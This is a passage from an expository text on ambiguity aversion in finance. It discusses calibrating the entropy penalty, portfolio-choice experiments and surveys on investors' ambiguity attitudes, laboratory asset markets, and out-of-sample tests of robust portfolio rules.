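The same h appears in asset prices. The investor's rule can be rearranged as m/σ = γσπ + ψσπ, which in her case is 0.25 = 0.15 + 0.10. The left side is the stock's Sharpe ratio, of which 0.15 compensates her for risk and 0.10, which equals |h|, compensates her for ambiguity. A measure of how hard it is to tell two models apart therefore limits how much of the premium on stocks we can attribute to ambiguity.

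Anderson and colleagues use this to study the equity premium puzzle, the finding that stocks have earned more than plausible risk aversion can explain. They put the best available reward for risk at about 0.25 per quarter. In their examples, worst cases that are hard to detect in 200 quarters of data account for up to about half of that reward.

They also point out that the calibration treats ψ differently from risk aversion. A person's risk aversion should be the same in every market, but a ψ chosen to keep the error rate constant has to change with the market. Suppose the investor moves to a stock with the same 5% excess return and a volatility of 40%. If ψ is really risk aversion, it stays at 2 and she holds 6%. If she wants her worst case to be as hard to detect as before, ψ rises to 12 and she holds 2%, even though she would have held the same amount in the first market either way.

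Anderson and colleagues call their statistical problem "too simple" because the statistician compares only two models, considers them equally likely and cannot wait for more data. Another difficulty is that an excess return of 7% is exactly as hard to distinguish from 5% as one of 3% is. The error rate shows that the investor cannot rule out the 3% return, but whether she should plan for it and ignore the 7% return is a matter of taste, and people's tastes vary a great deal.

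### Fifty portfolios each

In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014) tested 154 students and staff at Berkeley on a version of Ellsberg's 90-ball urn problem with prices added. One of three accounts would pay out. The subjects knew that one account had a probability of 1/3, and that the other two had unknown probabilities adding up to 2/3. In each of 50 rounds, the computer drew new prices and each subject divided a budget among the accounts. Each subject was paid for one round chosen at random.

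A subject can remove all ambiguity by putting equal amounts in the two unknown accounts. Risk aversion also leads people to spread their money, but it gives them no more reason to balance those two accounts than any other pair, so comparing the pairs separates ambiguity aversion from risk aversion. Ahn and colleagues dropped portfolios that were completely safe or fully concentrated and found a small but real effect. Subjects split their money nearly evenly between the two unknown accounts in 32% of the remaining cases, compared with 26% and 28% for the pairs that included the known account.

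They then fitted a model to each person, in which the worse of the two unknown payoffs gets a probability of ⅔α. A neutral person has α = ½, and someone who always plans for the worst possible proportions has α = 1. No subject's choices fitted α = 1, and the average α was 0.515, so the typical subject gave the worse payoff a probability of 34.3% instead of the neutral 33.3%. They could not reject neutrality for 66% of subjects, while 25% were significantly ambiguity-averse and 10% significantly ambiguity-seeking.

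Some of that aversion may be ordinary pessimism, a habit of giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known. When Ahn and colleagues allowed for pessimism as well, the share of ambiguity-averse subjects fell to 10% and the share of ambiguity-seeking ones to under 3%. They contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Halevy, in which only 20% of subjects behaved neutrally. Halevy's method did not allow for random errors, so any small deviation counted against neutrality. The test by Ahn and colleagues, with 50 noisy choices per person, could easily miss a mild aversion, so "neutral" means only that the test detected no departure from neutrality.

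The experiment is also evidence about which criterion to use. Many subjects chose equal amounts in the unknown accounts over a range of prices. An interval of models produces this behaviour, for the same reason that it keeps an investor out of a stock over a range of expected returns. An entropy penalty doesn't, because ambiguity has almost no effect on a multiplier trader when the imbalance is slight, so she would adjust the amounts with every change in price. Most models of order execution and mean-field trading use the entropy penalty because it is tractable. It seems to fit behaviour less well, although the subjects also tended to balance the other pairs, which neither kind of ambiguity aversion explains.

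### Investors and real assets

In the spring of 2018, 295 members of a representative Dutch household panel who owned financial assets answered questions about investments rather than urns. The four investments were a company stock they knew, the Amsterdam stock index, a world stock index and Bitcoin. In a typical question, investors chose between €15 if the Amsterdam index rose by at least 4% in a month and €15 with a known chance. The researchers looked for the chance at which each investor switched. Some respondents were paid according to one of their choices.

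Each question was paired with one about the opposite event. An investor who thinks such a rise has a 30% chance, and has no aversion to ambiguity, switches at 30% for the rise and at 70% for its opposite. If she is more pessimistic about the index, she might switch at 20% and 80%, which still add up to 100%. If she is ambiguity-averse, she finds both bets less attractive, and the sum is below 100%. Risk aversion doesn't affect her answers because every option pays €15 or nothing. The design therefore separates ambiguity aversion from risk aversion and from pessimistic forecasts, which portfolio data alone can't do.

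The average shortfall was 16 percentage points for the familiar stock, 17 for the Amsterdam index and Bitcoin, and 21 for the world index. About 58% of investors were ambiguity-averse, 30% were ambiguity-seeking and 12% were neutral. An investor who was averse towards one asset was usually averse towards the others, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.74. Ambiguity aversion is distinct from risk aversion, but the more risk-averse investors also tended to be more ambiguity-averse.

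A second measure captured how far people treated all the events as equally likely, which one can read as how much ambiguity they perceived. With inconsistent answers excluded, it averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the familiar stock and between 0.72 and 0.75 for the other three. It was lower among investors with more education and financial knowledge. This fits the smooth criterion better than the multiplier criterion, because the smooth criterion separates perceived ambiguity from the dislike of it.

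Perceived ambiguity also predicted what people owned better than ambiguity aversion did. Moving from 0 to 1 on the perceived-ambiguity scale lowered the probability of owning an asset by about 4 percentage points, or 13 after a correction for measurement error. The effect of ambiguity aversion was weak and lost significance after controls for age, income and similar characteristics. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, which used a related method, also found only a weak link between ambiguity aversion and owning stocks, and a clearer one for the tendency to treat events as fifty-fifty. Models in which a higher ψ keeps people out of the market may therefore focus on the less important part of people's attitude to ambiguity.

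If an investor's reference model gives each of the three possible price ranges a probability of one third, the survey's shortfall of 18 points on bets of €15 implies a ψ of roughly 0.05 per euro, thousands of times higher than the 0.000008 of the most cautious seller. A trader with that ψ and 100,000 shares to sell would fear that a $50 share would start out drifting down by around $5,000 a day. So either people are far less ambiguity-averse about large sums, or the unscaled entropy penalty misrepresents how caution grows with the stakes. The scaled penalties avoid this absurd result, but the survey doesn't show which scaling is right.

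### When ambiguity-averse people trade with each other

Bossaerts, Ghirardato and colleagues (2010), in *Ambiguity in Asset Markets*, use theory and laboratory markets to argue that differences in ambiguity aversion work differently from differences in risk aversion. A more risk-averse trader holds less of a risky security, while a sufficiently ambiguity-averse trader refuses, over a range of prices, to hold an ambiguous position at all. Ahn and colleagues report that such refusals appeared in the experiments, and that the variety in traders' attitudes had important effects on both prices and holdings. Ambiguity aversion may therefore affect prices even if 58% of investors are averse and 30% like ambiguity, because purchases by the second group might not fully offset sales by the first.

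Traders who refuse to hold the securities because of ambiguity aversion can still affect the price, even if they are a minority, because others must hold the securities instead. If a quarter of otherwise identical traders stay out, the rest must each hold a third more, and they will do so only at a lower price.

*On Booms That Never Bust* examined a type of laboratory market known for producing price bubbles. Prices tended to be lower when the asset's fundamental value was ambiguous than when it was merely risky, as expected. Bubbles formed in both cases, but they did not crash in the ambiguous markets. Ambiguity aversion makes individuals hold smaller positions, but here it did not prevent overpricing and may have removed whatever normally ends it.

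*Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice Puzzles* measured Americans' attitudes to ambiguity with Ellsberg urns and compared them with the respondents' actual portfolios. Mukerji and colleagues highlight its finding that more ambiguity-averse investors were more likely to cut their stock holdings during the financial crisis.

This matters for the work of Mukerji and colleagues, who predict trade of this kind. In their model, all investors share the same beliefs, and a public announcement leads to trade if and only if some are more ambiguity-averse than others. In a simplified version with one stock, an investor's holding is proportional to 1/(γs² + δv), where s² is the total variance of the return, v is the variance that comes from not knowing its mean, and δ is her ambiguity aversion. Suppose there are two investors with γ = 3, one with δ = 0 and the other with δ = 10. If the stock's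 own volatility is 20% and the uncertainty about its mean has a standard deviation of 6%, the investor with δ = 0 owns 56% of the shares. An announcement that doubles this standard deviation to 12% raises her share to 65%, so about 9% of the company changes hands. If both investors had the same δ, each would own half before and after the announcement, and only the price would change.

A bigger shock to uncertainty causes more trading. The price need not move much, since the same announcement can bring good news about profits that offsets the extra doubt. Kandel and Pearson documented in 1995 that heavy trading often follows earnings announcements without a large change in price, which is hard to explain if everyone has the same beliefs and only risk matters. But they attributed this to investors interpreting the news differently, and trading volume alone cannot show whether that or ambiguity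 is the cause. The direction of trade might, because after a rise in uncertainty, ambiguity-averse investors should sell to the others whatever the news about profits. The crisis finding fits this.

### Do robust portfolios perform better?

An investor who only wants good results may use a robust rule whatever her attitude to ambiguity, provided it performs better. In *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty* (2007), Garlappi and colleagues tested a rule that assumes the worst mean return within the estimation error. On international and domestic data, the robust portfolios changed less over time than both the classical and the Bayesian ones. They also had a higher Sharpe ratio out of sample, where each portfolio used only data from before the period in which it was judged.

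In several special cases, the rule moves the classical portfolio either towards cash or towards the portfolio with the lowest variance. Moving a constant fraction of a portfolio into cash does not change its Sharpe ratio, because excess return and volatility fall in the same proportion. So the improvement must come from a better mix of assets or from being cautious at the right times. Either way, we can infer little from it about the lone investor with one stock, whose robust rule only makes her position smaller.

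Anderson and Cheng, in *Robust Bayesian Portfolio Choices*, combine Bayesian learning with robustness, which this literature usually treats as competing approaches. Their investor adds a new model every period, updates the probabilities of all her models and then chooses a robust portfolio. On a majority of 24 datasets, she achieved higher Sharpe ratios than several leading strategies, including the equal-weighted portfolio, a simple rule that is hard to beat. This is more convincing than success on a single dataset, but the main comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from learning and how much from robustness.

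Portfolio tests are limited by the same shortage of data that investors face. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from 30 years of returns has a standard error of about 0.18, so a difference of 0.1 between two unrelated strategies would be too small to detect. Strategies with similar holdings are easier to compare. Even a higher Sharpe ratio does not show that the investor was right to be ambiguity-averse, because a suitably risk-averse investor, or one who discounts noisy estimates for purely statistical reasons, might have held the same portfolio.

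### A test for the crowd

None of these experiments, surveys or portfolio comparisons tests a mean-field game. Ahn and colleagues' subjects and the Dutch investors chose alone, at prices they could not influence. Bossaerts and colleagues' traders set prices together, but their experiment is based on competitive equilibrium theory, in which traders don't need to forecast how fast the others will sell.

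Records of real orders would not be enough to identify ambiguity aversion, because a crowd that doubts the drift sells on the same schedule as one that dislikes inventory. An experimenter would have to control what the traders know. The experiment could give half the participants shares to sell by a deadline and the other half an equal number to buy, so that their orders cancel. Participants would know the probabilities behind the random part of the price in only some sessions. Dislike of inventory would make both sides hurry equally in every session. If both sides hurried more when the probabilities were unknown, that would be evidence that buyers and sellers prepare for opposite worst cases.
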